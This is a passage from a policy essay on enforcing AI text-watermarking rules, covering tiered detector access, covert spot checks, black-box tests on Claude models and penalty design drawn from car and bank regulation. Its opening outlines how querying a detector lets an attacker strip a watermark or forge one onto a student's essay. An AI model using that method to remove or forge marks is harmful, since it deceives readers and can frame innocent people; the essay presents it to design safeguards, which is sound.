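Every arrangement that lets more people measure a mark also lets more people attack it. Under the simple scheme, a 400-word article marked at full strength has about 240 words from the secret half of the vocabulary, and a detector set to 1% false positives flags articles of that length with 224 or more. Someone without a detector who wants to remove the mark has to replace words blindly. Each replacement lowers the count by only a tenth of a word on average, so they would have to replace about 170 of the 400 words.

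If a detector returns a score, the attacker can change one word, query it again and keep the change only if the score falls, which happens about three times in ten. After about 60 queries and 17 changed words, the article passes as unmarked. Forgery uses the same method but keeps the changes that raise the score. A student's own essay contains about 200 favoured words by chance, so someone who wanted to frame the student could push it over the threshold with about 100 queries and 24 changed words. In schemes where a word's neighbours matter, as in Claude's, each change also affects a few other words, so the attacker needs more attempts.

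Forging a developer's mark is a more serious risk than removing it, because forgery can harm an innocent person and normally requires the key or many results from a detector. A second chatbot can already remove the mark by paraphrasing the text, without any detector. Restrictions on access should therefore focus on preventing forgery, and the risk of removal alone is a weak reason for a developer to keep researchers out.

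Tiered access gives each group only the detail it needs:

| Group | What they receive | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The public | "Found", "not found" or "too short to tell" | A daily limit, and refusal of near-identical texts |
| Verified researchers, journalists and fact-checkers | A score with some random noise added | Named accounts and a contract |
| The assigned auditor | Exact scores, and use of the key inside a sealed device | Confidentiality, and a log of every query |
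| The authority | A copy of every detector version | A split key and offline storage |

The noise in the researchers' row hides the effect of a single edit from an attacker but still lets a researcher measure averages. Changing one word in a 400-word article moves its score by 0.1. If the detector adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can't tell whether a single change helped. A researcher who averages 1,000 marked passages still gets the mean to within about 0.1, which is easily enough to notice that a developer has weakened its mark from an average score of four to three. The noise should depend on a secret and on the text itself, so that resubmitting a passage returns the same score and an attacker can't average the noise away. An attacker can still combine many changes in each query and work out their effects statistically, but that takes at least several hundred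 queries, and a run of nearly identical essays from one named account is easy to spot.

This suits the Code's access rules, which give researchers, media and civil society groups unlimited free queries. Limits on volume can't protect the mark from someone using a stolen researcher account, so noise and a log of unusual patterns must protect it instead. To spot near-identical texts, the detector must store something about earlier uploads. The Code bars it from keeping a verbatim copy but allows minimal data for security, so a short-lived fingerprint of each text would probably be lawful.

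The AI Office, or a body it appoints, should verify the experts and issue the accounts, so that developers can't shut out their critics. A developer that suspects an expert of forging marks could suspend that expert's account for a few days, but only the AI Office could close it.

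## Planning and running spot checks

In a spot check, the regulator or its agent buys output as an ordinary customer would and collects all of it before the developer hears of the test. This is the check most likely to expose a developer that gives stronger marks to the accounts it recognises. A researcher with a named account or an appointed auditor can also measure a mark, but the developer knows whose texts its detector is scoring.

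### The procedure

These steps assume the sample requirement set out earlier, under which the detector must recognise at least 95% of unedited 400-word passages when the tester sets the threshold at 1% false positives.

1. List every product whose output should carry a mark, including the web and phone apps, the free and paid plans, each model behind the API, and the same models on other companies' clouds. Save a dated copy of the developer's own page on what it marks, because these pages change.
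2. Draw prompts at random from a bank of several thousand that covers the published categories, and retire the ones used. At the start of the year the authority can publish a hash of the whole bank, and then let a public lottery number decide each draw. It can later prove that nobody picked awkward prompts on purpose.
3. Open ordinary accounts, spread over several weeks and countries. Thirty accounts with ten prompts each are better than one account with 300. If the developer gave a weaker mark to one account in five, a tester with three accounts would miss all the weak ones half the time, and a tester with 30 would miss them about once in 800 checks.
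4. Generate the output. Ask for about 500 words and keep the first 400, so that every passage has the same length. Download images the way a customer would.
5. Apply the standard alterations to copies of the samples, using published software and recording its settings so that the developer can repeat the work.
6. Run the detector after generating everything. Once a text reaches the detector, the developer can search its logs for the account that produced it, so that account is no use for a later check. Mix in 300 passages that people wrote, or a developer that recognised the authority's batch could have the detector return "found" every time. About three of the 300 should test positive, and eight or more will do so only about once in a hundred checks.
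7. Keep the evidence. For each sample, save the prompt, the output, the time, the product, the country, and the detector's signed result with its version number. Have an outside service timestamp a hash of the whole folder the same day.
8. Send the developer the prompts, outputs and results, and let it answer. It may be able to show that a server failed that morning or that some of the text fell under an exemption.
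9. Retest with new prompts and new accounts, on a date the developer doesn't know. Run the stored samples again too, since a different result would reveal a change to the detector.

The authority has to decide beforehand how to count unclear results. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose that detectors report "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". This suits a teacher, who should not accuse a student on weak evidence, but in a spot check it would let a developer report its hardest cases as inconclusive. Suppose the detector finds the mark in 270 of 300 passages, misses it in 10 and reports 20 as inconclusive. The detection rate is 96% if the authority ignores the 20 and 90% if it counts them as misses. The authority should count them as misses, because all 300 passages should have carried a readable mark.

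A check of this size is cheap. Three hundred passages cost a few dollars through an API, and 30 subscriptions at $20 add $600. Most of the expense is staff time, especially in the early rounds, before anyone has a prompt bank or a collection of human writing in Maltese.

### How many samples to take

Suppose the tester flags the developer if the detector recognises 278 or fewer of the 300 marked passages. A developer that exactly meets the 95% requirement will average 285 recognised passages, with a standard deviation of nearly 4, so the tester will flag it by chance about one time in 20.

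| True detection rate | Chance of a flag in one check | Chance of a flag in two checks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | under 0.1% | practically none |
| 96% | 0.5% | practically none |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 93% | 44% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 91% |

If 20 developers were all exactly at 95%, a round of spot checks would flag one of them on average. A single flag therefore justifies asking questions and testing again, but not a fine. An honest developer can easily protect itself by aiming for 96% or 97%.

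A developer with a true detection rate of 93% passes this check more than half the time. The tester can catch such developers more often by adding up the results of several checks. Over four checks, or 1,200 passages, the equivalent limit is 1,127 detections. The combined test still flags an honest developer about 5% of the time, but it catches the one at 93% about 90% of the time. These figures assume that every passage comes from its own prompt. Ten answers to one prompt resemble each other, so they give the tester less information than answers to ten different prompts.

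Three hundred passages are far too few to test 24 languages separately. A tester could pick one or two languages per check and take 100 extra passages in each. With the 85% minimum, the tester would flag a developer for 78 or fewer detections out of 100. This would flag a developer whose true detection rate is exactly 85% about 4% of the time, and one at 70% about 97% of the time.

For edited text, the sample requirement is 75% detection after software replaces a tenth of the words, and the limit is 212 detections out of 300. A failure on this test can reflect the watermark's design as well as its strength. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if the key depends on the four preceding tokens, replacing one token spoils its own signal and that of the next four. When software replaces each token with a 10% probability, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the signal survives. In the earlier example with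 a secret half of the vocabulary, the average score of a 400-word passage would fall from 4 to about 2.4, and the detection rate from 95% to about 50%. An honest developer with such a watermark might therefore fail, and would have to base the key on fewer preceding tokens or choose a stronger setting.

Checking whether a developer marks everything takes fewer samples. If 5% of a product's output is unmarked, 59 random draws give a 95% chance of including at least one unmarked item (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). If 1% is unmarked, it takes 299 draws.

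The tester also has to recognise an unmarked item. This is easy with signed metadata, which is either in the file or not. It is hard with 400-word texts, because the detector misses 5% of properly marked passages. Longer texts solve most of the problem. The detector in the example misses fewer than one in a thousand 800-word passages marked at full strength, so a "not found" result almost certainly means that the mark is faint or absent.

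### How American regulators retest cars

The United States has run a large programme of this kind since 1968. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no approvals, but tests a selection of products each year. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency buys new cars from dealers and picks equipment such as tyres and child seats at random from factories, warehouses and shops, so that it tests what a customer would get. Independent laboratories do the testing under contract.

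In 2023 NHTSA's compliance programme ran 117 new vehicle tests and 398 equipment tests, according to the agency's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. The number of vehicle tests per quarter ranged from 21 to 43. The table gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether many products failed or few. A regulator of marks should publish both the number of tests and the failure rate, as Energy Star does.

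When a car fails a regulator's test, the maker may review the procedure and the calibration of the instruments, examine the failed vehicle and question the laboratory staff. An engineer then decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a formal investigation. If the maker does not announce a recall, the regulator can make an initial finding and hold a public hearing before the final decision. AI developers should get the same chance to examine a failed test, since it is the best protection against a regulator's mistakes.

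NHTSA publishes its test procedures, but it can change them without notice, and it warns makers that passing the published test does not guarantee compliance with the standard. Makers should preferably test more strictly than the agency does, to leave a margin. A rule on marks should include the same warning, because the developer's duty covers all ordinary output and the tester's prompts produce only a sample of it.

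The Environmental Protection Agency checks carmakers' fuel-economy figures by retesting roughly 15 to 20% of models. In 2012, its checks led Hyundai and Kia to lower the figures for about 900,000 cars.

A tester checking a developer's marks needs many accounts and frequent repeats, because the developer can change a setting overnight or apply it to only some customers. Cars are easier to check in this respect, since those of the same model come off the same production line and a tester can learn a lot about the rest from buying one.

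Independent inspections usually find more violations than firms report themselves. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed a small field experiment in which Norway's environmental agency randomly assigned firms to different kinds of monitoring. On-site inspectors found more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves. Because the assignment was random, the most likely explanation is that the self-auditing firms left violations out.

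Telle also found that an audit improved compliance, but announcing more frequent audits had no effect. The Danish letters described earlier did change behaviour, but they told each taxpayer the probability of an audit that year. A general promise of more inspections may be too vague for anyone to act on. If the AI Office has the budget for either a publicity campaign or 20 more spot checks, Telle's results support choosing the spot checks.

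### Products that nobody checks

Testers tend to check the same things repeatedly. In the 1980s NHTSA tested about 23 of its 39 testable standards each year, choosing them for reasons such as a high failure rate the year before, a standard's newness or public interest. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* found that the agency had left some standards untested for long periods and had never tested others. An untested standard has no recorded failure rate, so it can't be chosen on that basis.

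When checking marks, a tester who wants to be fair might sample in proportion to use and so could easily miss a low detection rate in a small product. Suppose a developer's main chatbot produces 90% of its text and has a 97% detection rate, while an old model still sold through the API produces the other 10% and has a 60% detection rate. The overall rate is 93.3%, and a check of 300 passages, 270 from the chatbot and 30 from the old model, will flag the developer only about 35% of the time.

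Testing sixty passages from the old model alone would be enough to answer the question. If 53 or fewer detections counted as a failure, a product with a 95% detection rate would fail about 3% of the time, and the old model would fail practically every time. The smaller, targeted test is much better at finding the fault, and it also shows which product needs repair.

A developer has most reason to neglect products that few people test, such as older models, cheap plans, less common languages and apps that other companies build on its model. The authority could take half its samples from these products and the other half in proportion to use. Every product should have at least a small chance of selection in each round, because a developer could safely leave a weak mark on any product it knew would not be checked that year.

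### Dates that nobody can predict

Air monitoring in the United States gives the clearest evidence against checking on a schedule. Under the Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates fixed in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used daily satellite readings to compare the air near these stations on monitored and unmonitored days.

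*Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021), a press summary reposted on Slashdot, reports that air pollution was on average 1.6% worse when the monitors were off, based on data from 2001 to 2013. The difference is small, but it is hard to explain innocently because weather doesn't follow the monitors' six-day cycle. Where the authorities closed a station, pollution on the former monitoring days rose to the level of the other days.

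Zou found that the gap came from short-term cuts on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city risked breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

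Predictable checks would be even less reliable for marks than for air pollution, because a developer could strengthen its mark for a day by changing one number, while a factory has to slow production to clean the air for a day. If the AI Office tested in the first week of every quarter, a developer would need a strong mark for only four weeks a year.

One alternative is to draw lots every week, with a one-in-13 chance of a check for each developer. That averages four checks a year, and a developer that has just been checked is as likely as any other to be checked the following week. The drawback is that some gaps will be long. A developer has about a one-in-eight chance of going unchecked in any given six months. If the authority set a maximum gap, a developer still unchecked in the last week before the deadline would know a check was coming, so it seems better to accept the long gaps. The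 authority should also keep anyone with a stake in the result away from the draw, which could include officials of a government that is promoting its own national AI company.

A developer that can't predict a check may still notice one, for instance when hundreds of passages arrive at its detector, and take the detector offline. Something similar seems to happen with air monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 of them across the United States and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns seemed strategic. The rule that an unanswered query counts as a miss removes the benefit of taking a detector offline.

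### What a tester can learn without the key

Some developers have no working detector, and a tester may want evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's software. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents three tests that need only prompts and the model's answers. Each checks for a side effect of one family of watermarks.

One of the three tests, the fruit test that Desyatirikov tried on Claude, looks for word choices that shift with the few words just before them. Another looks for repeated answers. Some watermarks take their random numbers from a fixed list, starting at a random place each time, so the same prompt gets the same answer whenever the starting place repeats. If the list has 256 starting places, 1,000 requests for the beginning of a story will produce only about 251 different texts, while an unmarked model would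 produce 1,000.

The third test concerns watermarks that keep a memory of recent contexts and leave repeated ones unmarked. The tester has the model copy out a long random string and then choose between two fruits. The first request puts the string in the memory, so later answers are unmarked and show the model's natural preference. The tester collects 75 answers this way, then another 75 to the same question, waiting before each request for the memory to clear. If the preference differs clearly between the two sets, the model probably has such a watermark.

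Gloaguen and colleagues ran three tests on seven open models, and each test gave a positive result only for its own family of watermarks. At OpenAI's GPT-4o prices, the tests cost on average less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively. The tests detected no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, though the developers had not said that these models carried one. The researchers note that a developer with an entirely new kind of watermark could escape all three tests.

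Anthropic's models later made a better trial, because the company said which ones it marked and when. Desyatirikov ran the redesigned fruit test on two of them before and after they appeared on Anthropic's list of marked models. The figures show how far the share of answers with the model's favourite word moved between digit patterns:

| Model | Before marking | After marking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 points | 47 points |
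| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 points | 13 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not available | 57 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not available | 48 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not available | 39 points |

Sonnet 5's result is the most informative because the prompts stayed the same and the model refused none of them. Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why. A regulator that relied on this test would have recognised the other four models as marked but wrongly concluded that Haiku 4.5 was unmarked.

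The test can also give false positives. Desyatirikov found that naming a digit in the instructions made an unmarked open model prefer certain fruits, which looked like a watermark. Another version of the test passed every trial on an open model, then gave a positive result for Haiku 4.5 while Anthropic still listed it as unmarked. A regulator should therefore test each new model as soon as it appears and keep the results as a baseline for comparison later, when the developer's settings may have changed.

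Comparing accounts may be an even better use. The pattern of shifts in Sonnet 5 closely matched the pattern in Fable, as it would if the two models shared keys. If an auditor's account showed this pattern and ordinary accounts showed none, the developer would need to explain the difference. A match across many customers would also be some evidence that they share a key, although Nemecek and colleagues consider this impossible to establish from outside. But testing each model took between about 2,300 and 7,000 responses, compared with 300 for an ordinary spot check, and the result is almost no guide to how strong the mark is. The detector remains the main instrument wherever the tester can use one.

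### Legal powers and their limits

EU authorities may test AI systems covertly. The general market surveillance regulation (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) requires member states to give their authorities the power to acquire samples "under a cover identity", inspect them and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 74* confirms that authorities may use this power remotely. An official can therefore open a chatbot account under an invented name from the office.

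The AI Office has had the same powers over the biggest developers since the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026. It may use them before it opens an investigation, but it has to notify the company when it opens one. The Office should therefore finish its covert sampling first and open an investigation only if the results justify it. It may also appoint outside experts, order a company to explain its system, and order it to keep relevant data. The Office should send an order to keep the settings history with the notification, so that nobody can alter or delete the history first.

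The company then has at least 10 working days to reply before an authority takes a measure, except in urgent cases. The authority must also state its exact grounds. The AI Office must send its preliminary findings before it decides that a company has broken the law, and give the company access to the file on negotiated terms. The evidence from step 7 has to hold up at this stage, so the records need to be plain and complete. Authorities may use information in any format as evidence, so samples saved by a journalist or researcher can count too.

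A member state may require its national authorities to get a court's permission before using a power, which could slow down a covert test. All authorities have to act in proportion to the harm. Thirty accounts and a few hundred prompts seem modest by that standard, but trying to reconstruct a company's secret key would need a much stronger reason.

Developers' terms of service often forbid false names, automated queries and reverse engineering. A contract presumably can't take away a power that the law gives to a public authority, so its officials may still use these methods. University researchers acting privately have no such protection, so those working for an authority should have a written appointment that covers the accounts they open. In the United States, the government investigators who tested Energy Star with invented companies were acting for Congress. A private group that copied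 them could face a lawsuit.

The developer can also block the test accounts. Its fraud detection systems may mistake 30 new customers who all ask for 500-word product reviews for a spam operation. An authority shouldn't count a blocked account as a failed test, because a developer must provide the public with a working detector but does not have to serve every suspicious customer. The tester should replace the account, publish the number of blocks and ask the developer for the reasons afterwards. Mixing the test prompts with everyday questions makes blocks less likely.

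Data protection law also applies to covert tests. Prompts should contain no details of real people, and a cover identity should not use a living person's name or address. If volunteers supply samples from their own accounts, the authority should warn them that the developer may be able to identify those accounts from the texts.

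## Setting penalties and deciding who is liable

A single fine for every developer that misses a required detection rate would either ruin some honest developers or be trivial for dishonest ones. Suppose a spot check finds that a detector recognises only 90% of a developer's marked passages, when the law requires 95%. The developer may not have known, or it may have known and done nothing, told the authority that the rate was 96%, or reserved a strong mark for accounts that looked like auditors'.

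### Four wrongs

| What the developer did | What the authority has to prove | Suitable sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Let the mark fail by accident | Two failed checks in a row | Repair by a deadline, and pay for the retest |
| Left a known failure unrepaired | The failed checks, and the date on which the developer knew | A daily fine that grows until the repair |
| Reported false results | The report, and records that contradict it | A fine that doesn't depend on how weak the mark is, and personal liability for anyone who knowingly signed |
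| Weakened the mark deliberately, or strengthened it only under test | The settings history, messages between staff, or different marks on different accounts | Loss of the whole gain, a fine on top, and prosecution of the people responsible |

A developer that deliberately weakens its mark will call it an accident, and will often get away with that once because intent is hard to prove. The authority can partly solve this by sending the developer a letter with its failed results, after which the developer can't plead ignorance. If nothing has changed two months later, the developer has left a known failure unrepaired, and nobody has to prove what its engineers intended.

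Developers should face larger fines for lying about a failure than for admitting it. The EU's AI Act does the reverse. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is 3% of turnover, but the maximum for giving a false or misleading answer to an authority's request is only 1% (or €7.5 million, if that is higher). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, those maximums are €300 million and €100 million. A developer whose mark is hard to detect can admit it and risk the larger fine, or invent a good detection rate, risk another €100 million, and perhaps avoid both fines. China's power plants once faced a similar choice. The 1% fine also covers only replies to authorities, so it doesn't apply to a false detection rate on the developer's website.

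### Liability with and without fault

Under strict liability, an authority only has to prove that the company broke the rule. Under fault-based liability, it must also prove that the company was careless or acted on purpose.

Under American clean-air law, a carmaker may sell only cars that match the description in its application for a certificate, so every sale of a car that doesn't match is a violation, whatever the maker intended. Strict liability like this lets a regulator act on what it can measure without proving a state of mind, which it often can't do. It also gives developers a reason to keep a safety margin. But a large fine for an accident could push a developer to stay out of the market, or to make its mark stronger than the public needs, which would make its text somewhat worse.

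The AI Act lists intent and negligence among the factors for setting a fine. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a company under data protection law only for an intentional or negligent breach. The bar is low, because a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if its managers knew nothing about it. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a true accident would lead to an order to repair the mark but no fine, which seems about right.

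### Who may sue

In California, only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the current text in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), and a losing company must pay their legal costs. Morgan Lewis noted in August that private people have no right to sue under the law. Because the state has several hundred cities and counties, there are still more potential enforcers than there would be with a single agency.

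In the EU, national authorities and the AI Office impose the fines, and approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers harmed by a breach of the AI Act. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software and don't require fault, but they compensate people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a reader who believed an unmarked article would get nothing under them. A company that built its product on another developer's mark could sue under its contract if the contract promised a working mark.

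Letting private users sue for fixed damages would be a poor way to enforce marking rules. If every user could claim $100 for each unmarked image, a weekend-long bug could bankrupt an honest company. But a faint text watermark would lead to hardly any claims, because users can't tell that it is faint. Public authorities with testers are better placed to sue, and consumer organisations can act when the authorities are slow.

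### What carmakers paid

Four American cases give an idea of what regulators charge for accidents, flattering tests and fraud:

| Company and year | Vehicles or engines | Fines | Fines per vehicle or engine | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia, 2014 | 1.18 million | $100 million | $85 | Emission credits worth over $200 million, and about $50 million for audits and reforms |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | 590,000 | $4.3 billion | $7,300 | Up to $14.7 billion for buybacks and clean-air projects |
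| Cummins, 2024 | Nearly 1 million | $1.675 billion | $1,700 | Over $325 million for a recall and clean-air projects |
| Hino, 2025 | 105,000 | $522 million | $5,000 | Forfeiture of about $1.1 billion |

*Hyundai and Kia.* Before a laboratory fuel test, engineers let a car coast in neutral on a track and measure how quickly it slows down. They use the result to set the resistance of the laboratory's rollers, so a car that appears to coast well uses less fuel in the test. According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), Hyundai and Kia tested only at temperatures where their cars coasted farther, prepared the tyres to improve the results, picked favourable results instead of averages, and in some cases relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. EPA found this in 2012 by running its own coasting tests on production cars.

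The two companies had claimed unearned emission credits for about 4.75 million tons. Giving them up only undid the gain, so the $100 million penalty was the real punishment. US Attorney General Holder, in *Remarks by Attorney General Eric H. Holder Jr*, said it would send the message that "cheating is not profitable". Whether that is true depends on the chance of being caught. If the credits, worth $200 million, were the whole gain and being caught cost $350 million in total, cheating would still be profitable on average for a company that put its chance of being caught below 57%. The companies also had to compensate drivers for fuel, which lowers that threshold, but the better fuel ratings may have sold extra cars, which would raise it.

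The settlement also required audits by a team that had not done the original tests and could not see the original data. A developer that reported a wrong detection rate should have to retest its mark the same way.

Volkswagen paid much more per car because its software was deliberately designed to recognise the test. The gain is also better documented than in the other cases. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined the company €1 billion over 10.7 million cars. Only €5 million of that was punishment, the legal maximum for the offence, and the other €995 million was their estimate of what the company had gained. Volkswagen's worldwide bill has since passed €30 billion, about 30 times the estimated gain. On these figures, the fraud would have been profitable on average only if the chance of discovery was below about one in 30.

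Individuals also went to prison. An American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with US regulators, to seven years, and the engineer James Liang to 40 months, although he had cooperated. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers and gave two of them prison terms. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, faces charges in the United States, but Germany does not extradite its citizens there, and a German court halted his trial because of his health. Prosecutors have found it easier to convict the people who built or explained the software than the head of the company.

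Cummins makes the diesel engines in Ram pickup trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in ‘Defeat Device’ Settlement* (2024) reports that EPA found the defeat devices through tests it began after the Volkswagen scandal. Cummins disclosed a review of the engines in 2019 and, according to Equipment World's *Cummins to Pay Highest-Ever Clean Air Fine for Ram Pickup Engines*, worked with regulators for more than four years. It settled without admitting wrongdoing, and nobody has published an estimate of its gain. EPA requires Cummins to repair at least 85% of the trucks within three years or pay more. Without a repair target, a company could mail a letter to every owner and call the recall complete.

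Hino, a truck maker and Toyota subsidiary, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included altering and inventing emissions test data, according to the Justice Department's *Hino Motors, Ltd* (2025). ABC News' *Toyota's truck division Hino to pay $1.6 billion* reports that the company may not import its diesel engines into the United States during five years of probation, and that its payments in related civil cases count towards the forfeiture.

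Prosecutors said that the conduct "generated over $1 billion in gross proceeds", according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *Court Sentences Hino Motors Ltd., a Toyota Subsidiary*. Proceeds are sales, not profit, so if Hino made 10% on those sales, the fine and the forfeiture together came to about 15 times its profit. Basing a sanction on sales is a simple way to tie it to the gain, because a court can read sales from invoices, while the parties would dispute the profit.

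An AI authority could similarly be allowed to recover a developer's gain on top of the maximum fine. American criminal law allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain, and German law let the Braunschweig prosecutors add the gain to a tiny maximum fine. The AI Act lets authorities consider the gain, but the 3% maximum still applies. In the earlier example, even the maximum fine was too small to outweigh the developer's €50 million gain when the chance of being fined was 15%. Recovering the gain as well would make up the shortfall, at least for one year's gain. If a developer secretly weakened its mark, the authority could estimate the gain from the computation the developer saved and from any customers it won by hinting that its mark rarely works.

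### Banks that measure their own risk

Prosecutors took years over each of these cases, but bank regulators have a sanction that needs no prosecutor. Under rules that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, adopted in the 1990s, a large bank may use its own model to estimate how much it could lose on trading. This estimate, called value-at-risk, is the loss the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank must then hold capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, of at least three times its estimate for a ten-day period. A lower estimate saves the bank money, so the bank is tempted to underestimate its risk, just as a developer that reports its own detection rate is tempted to overstate that rate.

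Supervisors backtest the model by counting the days on which the bank lost more than its estimate. A correct model should produce two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. With up to four, the bank is in the green zone and the multiplier stays at three. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone and the multiplier rises in steps. With ten or more, it is in the red zone and the multiplier is four. The multiplier rises without anyone having to prove that the bank cheated. Even a bank with a correct model leaves the green zone by chance in about one year in nine, which is why the first steps are small. Newer Basel rules use a different measure of loss but keep the backtesting and the rising multiplier.

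The sanction is too weak. Suppose the honest estimate is €100 million, so the bank needs €300 million of capital. If the bank reports €70 million instead, and its daily results follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed the estimate about 13 times a year, putting it in the red zone. Its requirement is then four times €70 million, or €280 million, which is €20 million less than if it had reported honestly. The more serious threat is that the supervisor will investigate and make the bank replace its model.

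Banks seem to have used this leeway to under-report risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from some of the largest American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Losses exceeded the banks' risk estimates 0.54 times a quarter on average, close to the 0.63 expected from correct models. But after a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimates 1.17 more times in the following quarter. If the models were correct, the number would not depend on the bank's capital.

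Begley and colleagues address the fair objection that the banks that were short of capital in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 may simply have had bad models. They compare banks just above and just below the line between four and five exceptions, where the yellow zone begins. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces much of the penalty for being there, so it loses less from further exceptions. Its model is unlikely to get much worse at exactly the fifth exception, though a bank with five may have had a slightly worse model to begin with.

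The effect was also stronger at banks with large trading businesses, after a bank's shares had done badly, and when the whole financial system was under stress. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in loans that several banks made together. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, especially when the loan was large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

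If developers behave like banks, they will be most tempted to weaken their marks when they are short of money or losing customers. The AI Office could test a developer more often after a price war or a round of job cuts.

### Charges that rise with each failure

An automatic charge for marks should cost more than the developer saves. Suppose the authority makes four spot checks a year, each of which flags a developer exactly at 95% about one time in 20. The first failed check in a year costs nothing beyond the repair. The second costs 0.1% of turnover, the third 0.2% and the fourth 0.4%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

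| True detection rate | Chance of two or more failed checks in a year | Average yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4% | €0.15 million |
| 93% | 59% | €12 million |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | €62 million |

A developer that meets the requirement pays almost nothing, while one at 90% pays more than the €50 million it gained in the earlier example. The charge applies without proof of intent. The EU would need a new law for this, because the AI Act has no automatic charges.

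Penalties should rise with repeated failures because repetition is evidence that the cause is not just bad luck. An honest developer may fail once by chance, but is very unlikely to fail three times in a year that way. The simplest economic models of punishment ignore this evidence and set the same penalty for a repeat offence as for a first one, because both do the same harm. EU competition law does take repetition into account, and can raise a cartel member's fine by up to 100% for each earlier offence. The authority should count failures across a whole corporate group and carry them over from one model to the next, so that a developer cannot wipe its record by releasing a new version. The count should also expire after a few years, so that a developer that has repaired its mark has a reason to keep it working.

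Under a rising scale, as under the daily fine, the authority must send the developer the results of each failed check before it runs the next one. Otherwise it could run four checks in a week and charge the top rate for a single fault that the developer never had a chance to repair.

### Lower penalties for owning up

A developer often finds a fault in its mark before anyone else does. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how to get offenders to report themselves without making the offence more attractive. The authority should charge a company that comes forward a fixed sum equal to, or just below, the fine for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine is €300 million and the chance is 15%, the company pays €45 million for reporting itself. On average it would pay the same if it stayed silent, so the law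 deters as much as before. The authority saves the cost of catching companies that confess, and companies that dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay.

The discount can't make up for a law that deters too little. A developer that gains €50 million would still weaken its mark, report itself, pay €45 million and keep €5 million. If the authority demanded more than €45 million from those who confess, the developer would stay silent. The only remedy is a higher chance of being caught. Monthly outside measurement might raise that chance to 45%, which would bring the expected fine to €135 million. The authority could then charge a company that confesses almost that much, and weakening the mark would no longer be profitable.

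The discount should be open only to companies that report before the authority or the public knows. Once a newspaper has reported that a developer's mark has failed, the developer no longer faces only a 15% chance of being caught, so a €45 million bill would be too low. A developer that promptly reports a true accident should pay nothing, because a penalty would give its engineers a reason not to look for faults.

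Since 1995, EPA's Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for companies that promptly disclose a violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003 (Toffel and Short, 2007, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*). Many of the reports concerned paperwork, and companies seem to have used the policy mainly for minor violations.

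The evidence on whether companies improve after reporting their own violations is mildly encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. An earlier version of the study found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities that already had clean records, and none among those with a poor history. Facilities chose whether to report, so those that did might have improved anyway. The EPA inspected facilities less often after they reported, which seems a reasonable reward for companies with clean records but a risky one for others.

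Reporting a problem does not always bring much leniency. According to Construction Equipment's *Hino to Pay $1.6B in Emissions Fraud Settlement*, Hino told American authorities about its problems in 2019 and was praised for its cooperation, but the case includes engines it sold as late as 2022. A developer that reports a weak mark but does not fix it should lose the discount for reporting.

### Engineers who report oil dumping

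Sometimes a company won't report its own violations but one of its employees will. Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship, and international rules let the crew pump it overboard only after a separator has removed nearly all the oil. The crew must record each discharge in an oil record book. Some crews have bypassed the separator with a hose or pipe and falsified the book. The United States usually can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas, so prosecutors charge the company with bringing a false record book into an American port.

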